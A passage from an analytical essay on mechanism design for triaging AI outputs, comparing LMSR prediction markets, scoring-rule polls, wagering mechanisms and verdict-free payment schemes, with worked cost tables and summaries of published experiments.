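If all quantities start at zero, the sponsor's loss under the LMSR is always less than *b* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of possible verdicts. When verdict *i* occurs, the sponsor pays out *qᵢ* and has collected *C*(*q*) − *C*(0), so it loses *qᵢ* − *C*(*q*) + *C*(0). The sum inside *C*(*q*) contains exp(*qᵢ* ÷ *b*) plus other positive terms, so *C*(*q*) is larger than *qᵢ*. The loss is therefore less than *C*(0), which equals *b* ln *n*. With two verdicts and an opening price of 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or about 69 cents per output when *b* is $1.

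For any other seed, the sponsor's loss is *b* ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀), where *p*₀ and *p* are the opening and closing prices of the verdict that occurs. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the loss is at most *b* ln(1 ÷ *p*₀). The sponsor pays this maximum only if traders end up certain and correct. If they move the price the wrong way, the sponsor makes money. *Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2012) proves a general version of this result, in which the loss equals the maximum minus a measure of how far the closing price is from the truth.

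If closing prices are calibrated, the same formula gives the sponsor an expected loss of *b* × KL(π‖*p*₀) on a contract that closes at π, where KL is the divergence used earlier to calculate traders' profits. On average, the sponsor therefore pays *b* times the information that traders add to the seed.

In the running example, 500 of 10,000 outputs are defective. The table shows what the sponsor would pay with *b* set to $1 if traders discovered every verdict. In the last row, a model has sorted the outputs into 1,000 with a 30% risk of being defective and 9,000 with a 2.2% risk.

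| Seed price | Largest possible loss | Loss if traders discover every verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every output | $6,931 | $6,931 |
| 5% for every output | $29,957 | $1,985 |
| The model's 30% or 2.2% | $35,464 | $1,570 |

Hanson advises opening the market at the sponsor's own best estimate, since any other opening price raises the expected loss. Opening at 50% would waste $4,946 on paying traders to reveal that about 5% of outputs are defective, which the sponsor could learn from past reviews. Using the model's scores to set opening prices saves another $415. Opening every contract at 1% would be overconfident and would cost the sponsor $2,398 if traders were fully informed.

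Seeding at 5% makes the largest possible loss more than four times as high as seeding at 50%, because the sponsor can lose up to $3.00 on each defective output whose market opened at 5 cents. But the sponsor would lose $29,957 only if all 10,000 outputs were defective and traders knew it. A sponsor with a record of past verdicts can treat that as practically impossible, though it should still plan for months with unusually many defects.

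### The price of information

One way to understand *b* is as the price the sponsor pays for information. Before anyone looks at an output with a defect risk of *p*, the uncertainty about its verdict, called entropy, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

A trader who discovers the verdict can expect to make *b* × *H*(*p*), which is about 20 cents for an output priced at 5% when *b* is $1. A trader who learns something less conclusive can expect to make *b* times the average reduction in entropy. Information theorists usually measure entropy in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each bit costs the sponsor 0.693*b*, or 69 cents when *b* is $1. The 10,000 verdicts together contain about 2,860 bits.

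Imperfect evidence is worth little at this price. Suppose a trader has a test that flags 70% of defective outputs but also 10% of sound ones. A flag raises the probability of a defect from 5% to 27%, and a pass lowers it to 1.7%. On average, she earns 4.7 cents per output tested, less than a quarter of what she would earn by learning the verdict.

Traders can also earn far more for spotting a defective output than for confirming a sound one. With a 5% seed and *b* at $1, someone who knows that an output is defective can make $3.00, but only 5 cents if they know it is sound. This suits triage, because even a small subsidy gives people a reason to report defects they already know about.

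However, the sponsor pays for information whether or not it changes which outputs get reviewed. A trader who correctly raises a price from 60% to 95% expects to make 33 cents, even though reviewers would probably have checked that output anyway. A trader who correctly raises a price from 5% to 20% expects to make only 14 cents, even though her bet might get an output reviewed that would otherwise have been skipped. The LMSR rewards accuracy at every price, but a sponsor doing triage mostly needs accuracy near the cutoff for review.

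### Why fewer reviews don't make it cheaper

A sponsor that settles only 1% of its contracts would pay only 1% of the subsidy if it refunds the other bets and leaves payouts alone. If it instead scales payouts up to restore traders' expected profits, its expected loss is the same as if it settled every contract, and only the variability of that loss changes. The next table assumes that *b* is $1, that every contract opens at 5%, that traders discover all the verdicts, and that only randomly chosen audits settle bets.

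| Outputs audited | Payout multiplier | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $1,985 | $0 |
| 500 | 20 | $1,985 | $280 |
| 100 | 100 | $1,985 | $639 |
| 20 | 500 | $1,985 | $1,434 |

With 20 audits, each defect found costs the sponsor about $1,500, and in more than a third of periods the audits would find none. The largest possible loss is $29,957 in every row because the multiplier rises in exact proportion as the number of settled contracts falls. A sponsor that runs the market every week could let gains and losses average out over time, but one that runs it once would need a reserve.

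### What a trader's attention costs

So far *b* has been an arbitrary $1. Its useful range depends on what it costs a trader to find out whether an output is defective. Suppose this takes $2 worth of her time. At a price of 5%, knowing the answer is worth 0.1985*b* to her, so she will look only if *b* is at least $2 ÷ 0.1985, or about $10. At that level the sponsor pays about $20,000 to have all 10,000 outputs looked at, or $2 each. That leaves $5,000 of its $25,000 budget, enough for 100 reviews. Those reviews could find at most 100 defects, compared with 150 using the model's ranking without a market.

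If a look cost 5 cents, *b* could be about 25 cents and the total subsidy about $500. The sponsor could still afford 490 reviews, and with perfect information each would find a defect. The case for the market therefore depends heavily on whether cheap traders, such as AI models, can tell good work from bad.

The sponsor must pay as much for a less reliable look as for a reliable one, but it gets less information. With the imperfect test described above, *b* would have to be about $43 to justify spending $2 on an output. The sponsor would still expect to pay about $20,000 but would get less than a quarter of the information, and its largest possible loss would be over $1 million.

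A subsidy below the floor buys no new investigation. If *b* were $5 and a look cost $2, a trader wouldn't look at an output priced at 5%, because she would expect to make only 99 cents from it. Two things make the floor less severe than this example suggests.

The first is that traders can choose where to look. Suppose the sponsor seeds the market with the model's scores and sets *b* at about $3.30. Discovering the verdict is then worth $2 to a trader for an output with a 30% risk, but only about 35 cents for one with a 2.2% risk. Traders would look at the 1,000 riskier outputs and ignore the rest. The sponsor would pay about $2,000 instead of $20,000 and find 300 of the 500 defects. It could get the same result by hiring someone to look at those 1,000 outputs for $2 each, if it knew whom to hire. According to Hanson, one advantage of markets is that the sponsor doesn't need to know who is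 expert in what, because traders choose their own topics and lose money when they overrate themselves.

Some traders already know whether an output is defective. A programmer may have run into a bug while using a colleague's change, or a customer service agent may know that an answer cites a policy the company has withdrawn. These traders only need to earn enough to cover the trouble of placing a bet. If a bet takes ten seconds and the trader's time is worth $60 an hour, that is about 17 cents. When the market puts the chance of a defect at 5%, a *b* of 6 cents is enough for a trader who knows the output is defective to earn that much. For a trader who knows the output is sound, *b* would have to be about $3.25.

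Competition between traders, however, raises the sponsor's cost. Only the first trader to discover a verdict can profit from it, because her trade moves the price to where the next trader would have put it. If inspecting an output costs $2 and every trader has an even chance of finding that someone else has already traded on the verdict, a trader must earn $4 when she is first just to break even. The sponsor then pays double for the same information. Letting traders reserve an output for a few minutes would reduce the duplication, though it would also let them block each other.

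### Other market makers

Other designs change how much the sponsor can lose, at which prices it pays most, or when it stops paying.

Chen and Pennock describe a family of market makers with bounded losses. Each has a utility function, which assigns a value to every amount of money, and sets prices so that its expected utility stays constant. They prove the loss is bounded if the utility function either is undefined below some level of wealth or has an upper limit but no lower one. The LMSR corresponds to an exponential utility function. A logarithmic one gives a market maker whose price is harder to move at extremes. If both open at 50% with the same largest possible loss, moving the logarithmic market maker's price slightly takes about 60% more contracts than moving the LMSR's when the price is 5%, but about 30% fewer when it is 50%.

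That could be useful when most outputs are probably sound, but Chen and Pennock show that, for a given worst-case loss, no market maker of this general kind can be harder to move than another at every price. They also calculate the smallest possible worst-case loss for a market maker that must never become easier to move than some chosen level. With two verdicts, that minimum is 0.5*b*, while the LMSR's worst-case loss under the same limit is 0.693*b*. Switching from the LMSR could therefore reduce a sponsor's worst-case loss by at most 28%.

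Abernethy and colleagues start from the requirements a market maker should meet. Among other things, splitting a purchase into parts should not change its cost, buying a contract should never lower its price, and no trade should guarantee a profit. They show that any market maker meeting their requirements must use a convex cost function, which the designer can build from a bowl-shaped curve over the possible prices. Where the curve bends more sharply, prices move more slowly and traders earn more for correcting them. For the LMSR, this curve is *b* times negative entropy. A sponsor could instead choose a curve that bends most sharply around the expected review cutoff, to pay more for information that affects triage and less for the rest. Traders would still do best by reporting honestly, though they might find the payments harder to understand.

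The same framework helps with defects that outputs share. In the earlier example, forty reports contain the same wrong unit conversion. Forty separate LMSR markets that open at 5% with *b* at $1 would pay up to $3.00 each for that one discovery, or $120 in total. A joint market would pay $3.00 once if its opening prices reflected that the reports are either all right or all wrong. Hanson shows that a joint market never needs a larger expected subsidy than separate ones, and needs a smaller one when the events are related. Joint markets are hard to compute, however, because a market on *N* outputs must track 2^*N* combinations of verdicts. In 2003 Hanson put the practical limit for exact calculation at around thirty yes-or-no questions. Abernethy and colleagues avoid listing every combination by offering a limited set of contracts and working directly with the prices those contracts can have.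 For AI outputs, a contract on whether a batch contains a particular shared error would achieve much of the saving.

Another weakness of the LMSR is that the sponsor has to choose *b* before it knows how many people will trade. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) addressed this by making *b* grow with the volume of trade. The market maker's largest possible loss can then be close to zero, and if trading ends in certain positions, it profits whatever the outcome. Li and Vaughan describe the drawbacks in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*. The prices of all outcomes add up to more than $1, and traders can buy contracts but not sell them, so there is a range of beliefs at which nobody has a reason to trade. With a typical setting, a contract on a defect might cost 6 cents, while betting against the defect is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the risk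 is below 4%, so a trader who believes it is 5.5% would do nothing.

According to Li and Vaughan, a market maker of this type needs plenty of trade and disagreement to make a profit. Most contracts on AI outputs would have neither, so it suits a popular question much better than a long queue of obscure ones. A design that starts with a tiny *b* also offers the first trader almost nothing, and that trader may be the only one to look at a given output.

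*A Bayesian Market Maker*, by Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes a market maker with no guaranteed limit on its losses. It uses each trade to update its estimate of the contract's true value. The gap between its buying and selling prices is wide when the estimate is uncertain and narrows as the estimate becomes more certain. The paper compares it with the LMSR in 1,000 simulated markets on a contract worth between 0 and 100. When the true value occasionally moved by a modest amount, the Bayesian market maker made an average profit of 2,081, while the LMSR lost an average of 2,457. The Bayesian market maker's worst loss was 9,480, compared with 8,662 for the LMSR. When the value could jump anywhere, the Bayesian market maker's average profit fell to 603 and its worst loss rose to 50,184, while the LMSR never lost more than its limit of 8,664.

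These profits came from simulated traders who bought and sold random amounts on the basis of noisy estimates. A review market would have few such traders and could not run the 200 trading rounds per contract used in the simulations. More fundamentally, a market maker that breaks even provides no subsidy, so nobody is paying traders to look at outputs.

The sponsor may also want to stop paying for information once it becomes public. Suppose an automated test fails while trading is open, raising the risk of a defect from 5% to 60%. With *b* at $1, the fastest trader can make $1.14 in expectation by moving the price to 60%, even though the sponsor already has the test result. Dudík, Frongillo and Vaughan (2014) design market makers for this situation in *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information*. The simplest multiplies *b* and all the quantities by the same fraction, which leaves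 every price unchanged but reduces the profit from further corrections in proportion. Cutting *b* from $1 to 25 cents, for instance, would reduce a trader's reward for the same correction by three quarters.

A more elaborate version can stop paying for one fact while still paying in full for everything else, even if the sponsor doesn't yet know that fact. This works only for some kinds of facts, and the sponsor's worst-case loss stays within its original limit. For AI review, a sponsor can often avoid the problem by running its automated tests before trading opens and including the results in the seed price. Lowering *b* would help more with outside news, such as a customer's complaint.

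Few large markets outside research rely on these formulas. *pm-AMM* (2024), a proposal from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, lets a market's funders adjust the amount they offer over time. But Paradigm notes that most trading in cryptocurrency prediction markets uses order books, where traders post offers and wait for someone to accept them. Order books work when many people want to bet on the same question. With thousands of separate contracts, a trader could wait a long time for a partner, so a sponsor would probably need an automated market maker, and the LMSR is the natural default.

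### Choosing *b* for a fixed budget

Li and Vaughan report that people who run markets regard choosing the right liquidity in advance as a "black art". This is hard partly because *b* also affects how far each trade moves the price, and so how accurate prices are when there are few traders. Choosing *b* to fit a budget is simpler, because every loss in the LMSR is proportional to *b*. The sponsor decides how much it is willing to lose in the worst case it wants to budget for, calculates the loss in that case with *b* at $1, and divides the first amount by the second.

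Suppose it sets aside $2,500, the cost of 50 reviews, and opens all 10,000 contracts at 5%.

| Case the sponsor wants to afford | Loss with *b* at $1 | Highest affordable *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Every output is defective | $29,957 | $0.08 |
| 8% are defective | $2,868 | $0.87 |
| 5% are defective, as expected | $1,985 | $1.26 |

All three rows are for the case where traders discover every verdict. The first is too cautious for a sponsor with reliable data on past defects, and the last leaves no margin. The middle row is a reasonable compromise, but a sponsor that settles bets through only a few audits should choose a lower *b* or keep some money in reserve.

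The sponsor can then compare *b* with the cost of a trader's attention. With *b* at 87 cents, discovering the verdict on an output priced at 5% is worth 17 cents. If nobody can discover it for less than that, the sponsor will mostly hear from people who already know something. It could get more for its $2,500 by concentrating the subsidy on the 1,000 outputs to which the model gives a 30% chance of being defective. Even if 40% of them are defective, it can afford a *b* of about $3.59, which makes discovering a verdict worth about $2.20. Traders who can do so for $2 would then check all 1,000 outputs, and the sponsor would still have $22,500 for 450 reviews. About 300 would go to the defects that traders had found. The other 150 could audit the 700 outputs that traders had judged sound, with a payout multiplier of less than five. On the other 9,000 outputs, a *b* of 10 cents would offer 38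 cents to anyone who knew of a defect and add at most about $96 to the expected subsidy.

Finding 300 defects would double the number found using the model's ranking alone, but this assumes that a $2 check reveals whether an output is defective. With the test that catches 70% of defects and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, checking one of the 1,000 riskier outputs would be worth only about 65 cents. If traders can't run the test for less than that and don't already know much about the outputs, the sponsor should spend the $2,500 on 50 more reviews, which would find about 15 defects.

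## When is it better to pay forecasters by a scoring rule than to run a market?

A sponsor can also skip trading and ask a few forecasters, who may be people or AI models, for a probability on every output. It combines their answers, reviews the outputs that look riskiest, and pays each forecaster by a proper scoring rule when a verdict arrives. Researchers call this a prediction poll. It suits a sponsor that already knows a few capable forecasters and wants them to cover the whole queue. A market is more useful when knowledge is scattered among people the sponsor can't identify in advance.

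Polls work when few outputs get a verdict, for the same reason markets do. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that a scoring rule still rewards honesty when verification is unlikely, because multiplying every payment by the same probability doesn't change which report has the highest expected payment. If the combined forecast decides which outputs reviewers check, forecasters are tempted to exaggerate, as traders are, and random audits with scaled payments remove that temptation in both cases.

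### What separate payments cost

The sponsor should pay for improvement on the seed price, not for the raw score. Under the simple Brier rule, a forecaster who reports 5% for every output earns about 95 cents per output just for repeating the known defect rate. Subtracting the score that the seed price would earn removes that waste. With the logarithmic rule, a forecaster then earns exactly what a lone trader would earn under the LMSR for moving the price from the seed to her report.

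The two methods pay differently once there is a second forecaster. The market pays her only for improving on the price the first trader left, while the poll pays each forecaster for improving on the seed. If three forecasters each discovered all 10,000 verdicts, with *b* at $1 and a 5% seed, the poll would cost $5,955 and the market $1,985.

The gap is much smaller when forecasters know different things. The table shows the expected payment per output when three forecasters each run a test that flags 70% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones.

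| What the three forecasters know | Poll | Market |
|---|---|---|
| All run the same test | 14.1 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Each runs a test with independent errors | 14.1 cents | 11.2 cents |

Paying separately is therefore wasteful mainly when the extra forecasters add nothing, and then the sponsor could simply drop them.

A poll can be cheaper than a market when each forecaster has to do costly work. With *b* at $1, an independent test earns the first trader 4.7 cents on average but the third only 2.8 cents, because the price already reflects two tests. If a test costs 5 cents, the sponsor needs a *b* of about $1.80 to make it worthwhile for the third trader to test every output, and then pays about 20 cents per output in total. A poll can pay three forecasters 5 cents each, or 15 cents per output. A market lets the third trader skip outputs where another test is unlikely to matter, and a poll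 can do the same by consulting its third forecaster only when the first two disagree.

### Combining the answers

The simplest combination of *m* forecasts is their average:

*p̄* = (*p*₁ + … + *pₘ*) ÷ *m*

A sponsor with past verdicts can give better forecasters more weight:

*p̄* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on past Brier scores. It raised these weights to the fourth power, so the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the project, writes that a record of about twenty questions was enough for weighting to be useful. Twenty randomly chosen AI outputs would contain only about one defect, so a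 sponsor would need a longer record. The sponsor would get that record quickly if the same forecasters covered every output and reviewers gave hundreds of verdicts per period.

The project also extremized the average, which means pushing it toward 0 or 1:

*p* = *p̄ᵃ* ÷ [*p̄ᵃ* + (1 − *p̄*)*ᵃ*]

With *a* = 2, the value the project used, 70% becomes 84%. The formula is meant to correct for the average being too cautious, since each forecaster leaves out what the others know. But it keeps the averages in the same order, so it can't improve recall at budget. It also pushes every estimate away from 50%, which is the wrong reference point when defects are rare. If all the forecasters' evidence raises the estimate for an output from 5% to 27%, the formula lowers it to 12%.

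For triage, it makes more sense to push estimates away from the seed. Writing *L*(*p*) for the log odds, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], the sponsor can use

*L*(*p*) = *L*(*p*₀) + *a* × average of [*L*(*pᵢ*) − *L*(*p*₀)].

The right *a* is 1 if all forecasters share the same evidence and *m* if their evidence is independent given the verdict.

This version can change the ranking. Suppose output A has a 5% seed and three independent tests all flag it, so each forecaster reports 27%. Output B has a 30% seed, and one test flags it while two pass it, so the reports are 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Simple averaging gives 27% for A and 33% for B, which puts B first. Counting all the evidence with *a* = 3 gives 95% for A and 25% for B. But if A's three flags came from the same test, its risk would be only 27%. A sponsor therefore has to use its audits to learn how much its forecasters' errors overlap. Traders in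 a market have to judge the same overlap when they decide how far to move a price.

### Head-to-head comparisons

In theory, markets should do better. *Prediction Without Markets* gives the usual argument: if a panel of experts reliably beat a market, some trader would use the panel's forecasts to make money until the gap closed. In the model of *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), markets always beat polls because traders learn from each other over several rounds, while poll respondents answer once and at the same time. Both arguments assume that traders find it worthwhile to correct the price. When knowing a verdict is worth 17 cents, they could easily leave a mistake uncorrected.

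The main experimental test is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 study led by Atanasov that used the Good Judgment Project's forecasters. More than 2,400 people made forecasts on 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to a market, a poll answered alone, or a poll answered in teams. Traders traded with each other, with no subsidized market maker, and competed for rank by earnings. Poll forecasters competed on Brier scores. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, each season lasted ten months, teams had up to 15 members, and the comparison left out the "superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier seasons.

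Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave recent forecasts and skilled forecasters more weight and recalibrated the result. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

The groups also used different methods to share information, so the project ran another experiment in which the same people both traded and stated probabilities. It randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 questions and required them to state a probability before every order. The table compares market prices with several ways of combining those probabilities, using a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2.

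| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The difference between the best combination of stated beliefs and the market price was not statistically significant, but averaging that combination with the price beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, so the beliefs contained information that the price did not reflect. Beliefs did relatively better when few people were offering to trade near the current price and when the answer was months away. Prices did better just before a question closed. The experiment doesn't show that a poll can replace a market, because the participants could see the market price when they stated their beliefs.

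A newer comparison also favors forecasters over a market. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the company's superforecasters with the betting site Polymarket on the interest-rate decisions of four central banks. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket, and were more accurate on 76% of days. This is weaker evidence because Good Judgment sells forecasts, the two groups consisted of different people, and the 1,756 daily forecasts cover far fewer separate decisions.

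None of these studies resembles a review queue. The 2017 experiment had about nine participants per question, while a sponsor with 20 forecasters and 10,000 outputs has 500 questions per forecaster. That favors a poll, because the sponsor can assign outputs to people instead of hoping someone trades on them. But the polls did best on questions that took months to settle, and reviewers often judge AI outputs within days. The studies show most clearly that the method of combining answers matters at least as much as the choice between a market and a poll. In the second experiment, a better way of combining the same stated beliefs cut the error by a quarter.

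A sponsor can also use both methods. It can poll two or three AI models on every output, set the market's opening price to their combined forecast, and offer a small subsidy to anyone who can improve on it.

### Letting forecasters pay each other

In a wagering mechanism, the forecasters' own stakes fund the payments. Each forecaster reports a probability and stakes an amount *wᵢ*. Under the standard version, weighted-score wagering, she receives

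*wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *s̄*),

where *sᵢ* is her score under a proper scoring rule and *s̄* is the average of everyone's scores, weighted by their stakes. The payments always add up to zero, so the sponsor pays nothing.

Suppose three forecasters stake $1 each on an output and report a 30%, 5% and 5% chance that it is defective. If it is, their Brier scores are 0.51, 0.0975 and 0.0975, so the first forecaster wins about 28 cents and the others lose about 14 cents each. If the output is sound, the first forecaster loses about 6 cents and the others win about 3 cents each.

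Wagering provides free forecasts, but it pays people for finding things out only while less informed participants keep losing. A forecaster who expects to score below average should stake nothing, and once such forecasters leave, the rest have no one to win money from. Wagering therefore needs participants with another reason to take part, such as AI vendors competing for influence over the review queue.

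It can also reward people who know nothing. Suppose the forecasters in the example report 30% and 5%, and a newcomer stakes $1 on the midpoint, 17.5%. She makes a profit of about one cent whatever the verdict, because the average of two different forecasts always gets a better Brier score than the two forecasts get on average.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, adapt the method to language models. Their mechanism pays

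*wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *s*₋ᵢ − *cwᵢ*),

where *s*₋ᵢ is a benchmark that depends only on the other forecasters and *c* is a constant that makes large stakes expensive. If a model expects to beat the benchmark by *A*, its expected payment is *wA* − *cw*², which is highest when it stakes *A* ÷ 2*c*. A model that expects to do worse stakes nothing. Stakes therefore measure how much each model thinks it can add, and the mechanism uses them as weights in the combined forecast. Honest reporting is best whatever the others do, which the standard version guarantees only for forecasters who wouldn't change their minds after seeing other reports.

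In exchange, the sponsor can lose money. If scores run from 0 to 1, the most it can lose is 1 ÷ (4*c*) per output, or 50 cents when *c* is 0.5. If the benchmark is the average of the other models' scores, the rule still allows riskless profits. Using the score of the others' average forecast as the benchmark rules them out, but a model may then gain when a rival's forecast improves.

Luo and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with four language models of seven to nine billion parameters each. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one, which set the model's stake based on its internal state. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and only one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract. In the other tests, four different models answered without extra information. The table gives accuracy for the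 version that averages the other models' scores.

| Test | Simple average | Wagering | Central combiner | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy has the abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% (the copy with the abstract) |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 87.2% |

Wagering was good at finding the model that had information the others lacked. With eight copies, the simple average fell to 67.2% while wagering stayed at 87.1%. When every model had the same information, wagering did only a little better than the best single model, or slightly worse. The central combiner, a network with access to the internals of all the models, did at least as well as wagering in each of these tests. A sponsor that runs all the models itself can train such a combiner, so wagering makes more sense when outside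 companies supply the forecasts and keep their models private. The experiments don't show whether those companies would report honestly, because the researchers took each model's predictions from its output probabilities and trained only the stakes.

### Paying without verdicts

Random audits keep forecasters honest but make their payments erratic. A scheme that substitutes for the verdict where humans haven't reviewed an output could pay on every output. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, because evidence that they work is "sparse and weak". Many are also too complicated for participants to understand how honesty would pay.

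Peer prediction pays a forecaster according to how well her report predicts another forecaster's report. Suppose two forecasters each run the test described earlier, which flags 13% of outputs, and their errors are independent. The second forecaster's test flags 26% of the outputs that the first's flags and 11% of those it passes. The sponsor converts the first forecaster's report into the matching forecast, 26% or 11%, and scores it against the second's report. With *b* at $1, running the test and reporting honestly earns the first forecaster about 1 cent per output more than always forecasting 13%. If the sponsor scored her against a verdict instead, the gain would be 4.7 cents.

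This method replaces the verdict with the assumption that the other forecaster also ran the test and reported honestly. If both skip the test and call every output sound, each earns about 2.2 cents per output, more than twice the reward for honesty. Newer versions compare reports across many outputs so that blanket agreement pays less, but they can't detect a shared error. Two AI models that both mistake long code changes for defective ones would agree in a consistent pattern and get paid for it.

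A related approach is to score each forecaster against the average or median of other people's forecasts. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to receive no reward for accuracy, payment by an ordinary scoring rule, or payment for matching the forecasts of a reference group. Those paid to match the reference group were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. But the reference group consisted of superforecasters whom the researchers had scored against real outcomes. The result supports using a few trusted forecasters as a stand-in for verdicts, but those forecasters must still be scored against some verdicts themselves.

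The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues uses the final forecaster as its stand-in. If she reports *f*, an earlier forecaster who moved the probability from *p*₀ to *p* receives

*b*{*f* ln(*p* ÷ *p*₀) + (1 − *f*) ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]}.

This is the LMSR payment averaged over the final forecaster's belief. If everyone repeats the seed, the payment is zero, so lazy agreement is less attractive than in simple peer prediction. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them to judge their reports.

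The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Ordinary markets need the same independence for a comparable guarantee, but a verdict eventually exposes their mistakes. Without a verdict, a shared mistake can make the one person who is right lose money. Suppose she finds a real defect and raises the price from 5% to 90%, but later forecasters all miss the defect, dismiss her report and move the price to 2%. With *b* at $1, she loses $2.15. She would have earned $2.89 if a human verdict had confirmed the defect.

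*Evidence Markets*, the design that settles bets on the evidence traders submit, assumes that its language-model judge can tell good evidence from bad. After a set number of pieces arrive, the market draws the winning outcome at random, with better odds for outcomes that have more support. The randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it also makes settlement less reliable. Suppose a market settles after ten pieces of evidence and one trader holds two of them. With a high level of randomness, withholding them can shift the odds by at most 10 percentage points, but the market would settle as "defective" only 73% of the time even if all ten pieces pointed to a defect. Reducing the randomness enough to raise that figure to 99% also raises the limit on that shift to 50 points. The tradeoff is less severe when a market collects hundreds of pieces from many traders,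 which is unlikely for a single code change.

Traders don't check each other's evidence in this design, because someone who has bet that an output is sound would want to reject proof of a defect. A trader can instead stake money to challenge the judge's decision, but the same judge rules on the challenge. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model that produced the output, it could reject a valid proof twice, and the challenger would lose the stake. The paper acknowledges that the judge is a central point of failure but reports no experiment on how often such mistakes would happen.

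## How accurate are markets with few traders?

A contract on one of 10,000 AI outputs will probably attract only a handful of traders, and many contracts will attract none. A market with few traders or few trades is called thin. The record of busy election markets, though good, is a poor guide to how accurate thin markets are. Better evidence comes from laboratory groups of three, play-money markets on rowing races, and markets on whether repeat studies would confirm published scientific findings.

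### Three sources of error

Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, split the gap between a market price and the truth into three parts:

- Sampling error arises because traders have noisy evidence. Even the price they would reach by trading only with each other would be somewhat wrong.
- Market-maker bias is the pull that the automated market maker exerts on the price, usually toward where it opened.
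- Convergence error arises when trading ends before the price has settled.

A sponsor can reduce sampling error only by finding more traders or better ones. If traders' errors are independent, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many traders. Raising the liquidity parameter *b* reduces one of the other two parts and increases the other.

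A trader who cares only about her average profit moves the price all the way to her belief, whatever *b* is. Traders in this model dislike risk, so they stop short. For a yes-or-no contract under the LMSR, their behavior follows a simple formula. Let *a* measure how much a trader dislikes risk, and let *L* be the log odds, as before. If her belief is π and the price is *p*₀, her first trade moves the log odds by

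[*L*(π) − *L*(*p*₀)] ÷ (1 + *ab*).

If *N* equally cautious traders keep returning until nobody wants to trade, the price settles where

*L*(*p*) = [*N* × average of *L*(πᵢ) + *ab* × *L*(*p*₀)] ÷ (*N* + *ab*).

The market maker therefore has the same effect as *ab* extra traders who all believe the seed price is correct. Suppose the seed price is 5% and three traders believe the risk is 2%, 10% and 40%. Averaging the traders' log odds gives a probability of 10.3%.

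| How they trade | Closing price if *ab* = 0.1 | Closing price if *ab* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Once each, with the 40% trader last | 36% | 9.1% |
| Once each, with the 2% trader last | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| Repeatedly, until the price settles | 10.1% | 7.2% |

When *b* is small, the last trader nearly sets the price, so the order in which traders arrive determines whether the output is near the top or bottom of the review queue. A large *b* keeps any single trader from moving the price much, but with few traders the price stays close to where it started. The small *b* gives a more accurate price only if traders keep returning to trade.

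Dudík and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten traders and five possible outcomes. A larger *b* gave lower error with few trades, and a smaller one did better as trades accumulated. Contracts on AI outputs will mostly get few trades, which favors a larger *b* than the budget alone would suggest. But their simulated traders don't learn from the price. A real trader who thinks the probability is 40% and sees someone push the price down to 2% might wonder what that person knows, so the swings in the table are probably too wide.

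The pull toward the seed biases the price relative to the traders' average opinion, but it makes the price more accurate if the seed comes from a decent model and the traders are guessing.

Random audits with scaled payouts also make cautious traders move prices less. If each output has a 1 in 96 chance of being settled and the sponsor multiplies gains and losses by 96 to compensate, a cautious trader behaves as though *b* were 96 times larger. Suppose *b* is $1, the price is 5%, and a trader who believes the risk is 20% would pay $43 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $100 (*a* = 0.01). She would move the price to 19.8% if settlement were certain, but only to 10.4% under random audits. Other traders with the same view could move it further, but on most outputs there won't be any.

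### Groups of three

The best-known experiment on very small groups, *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008), compared an LMSR-style market with three alternatives. Caltech undergraduates took part in groups of three and were paid about $35 each. Every group used two of the four methods, for eight rounds each.

In the simple task, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, which landed heads 20% and 40% of the time. Each student saw a few flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. The complex task used three coins in an unknown order, two of them correlated, and the group had to estimate the probability of each of the eight combinations of heads and tails.

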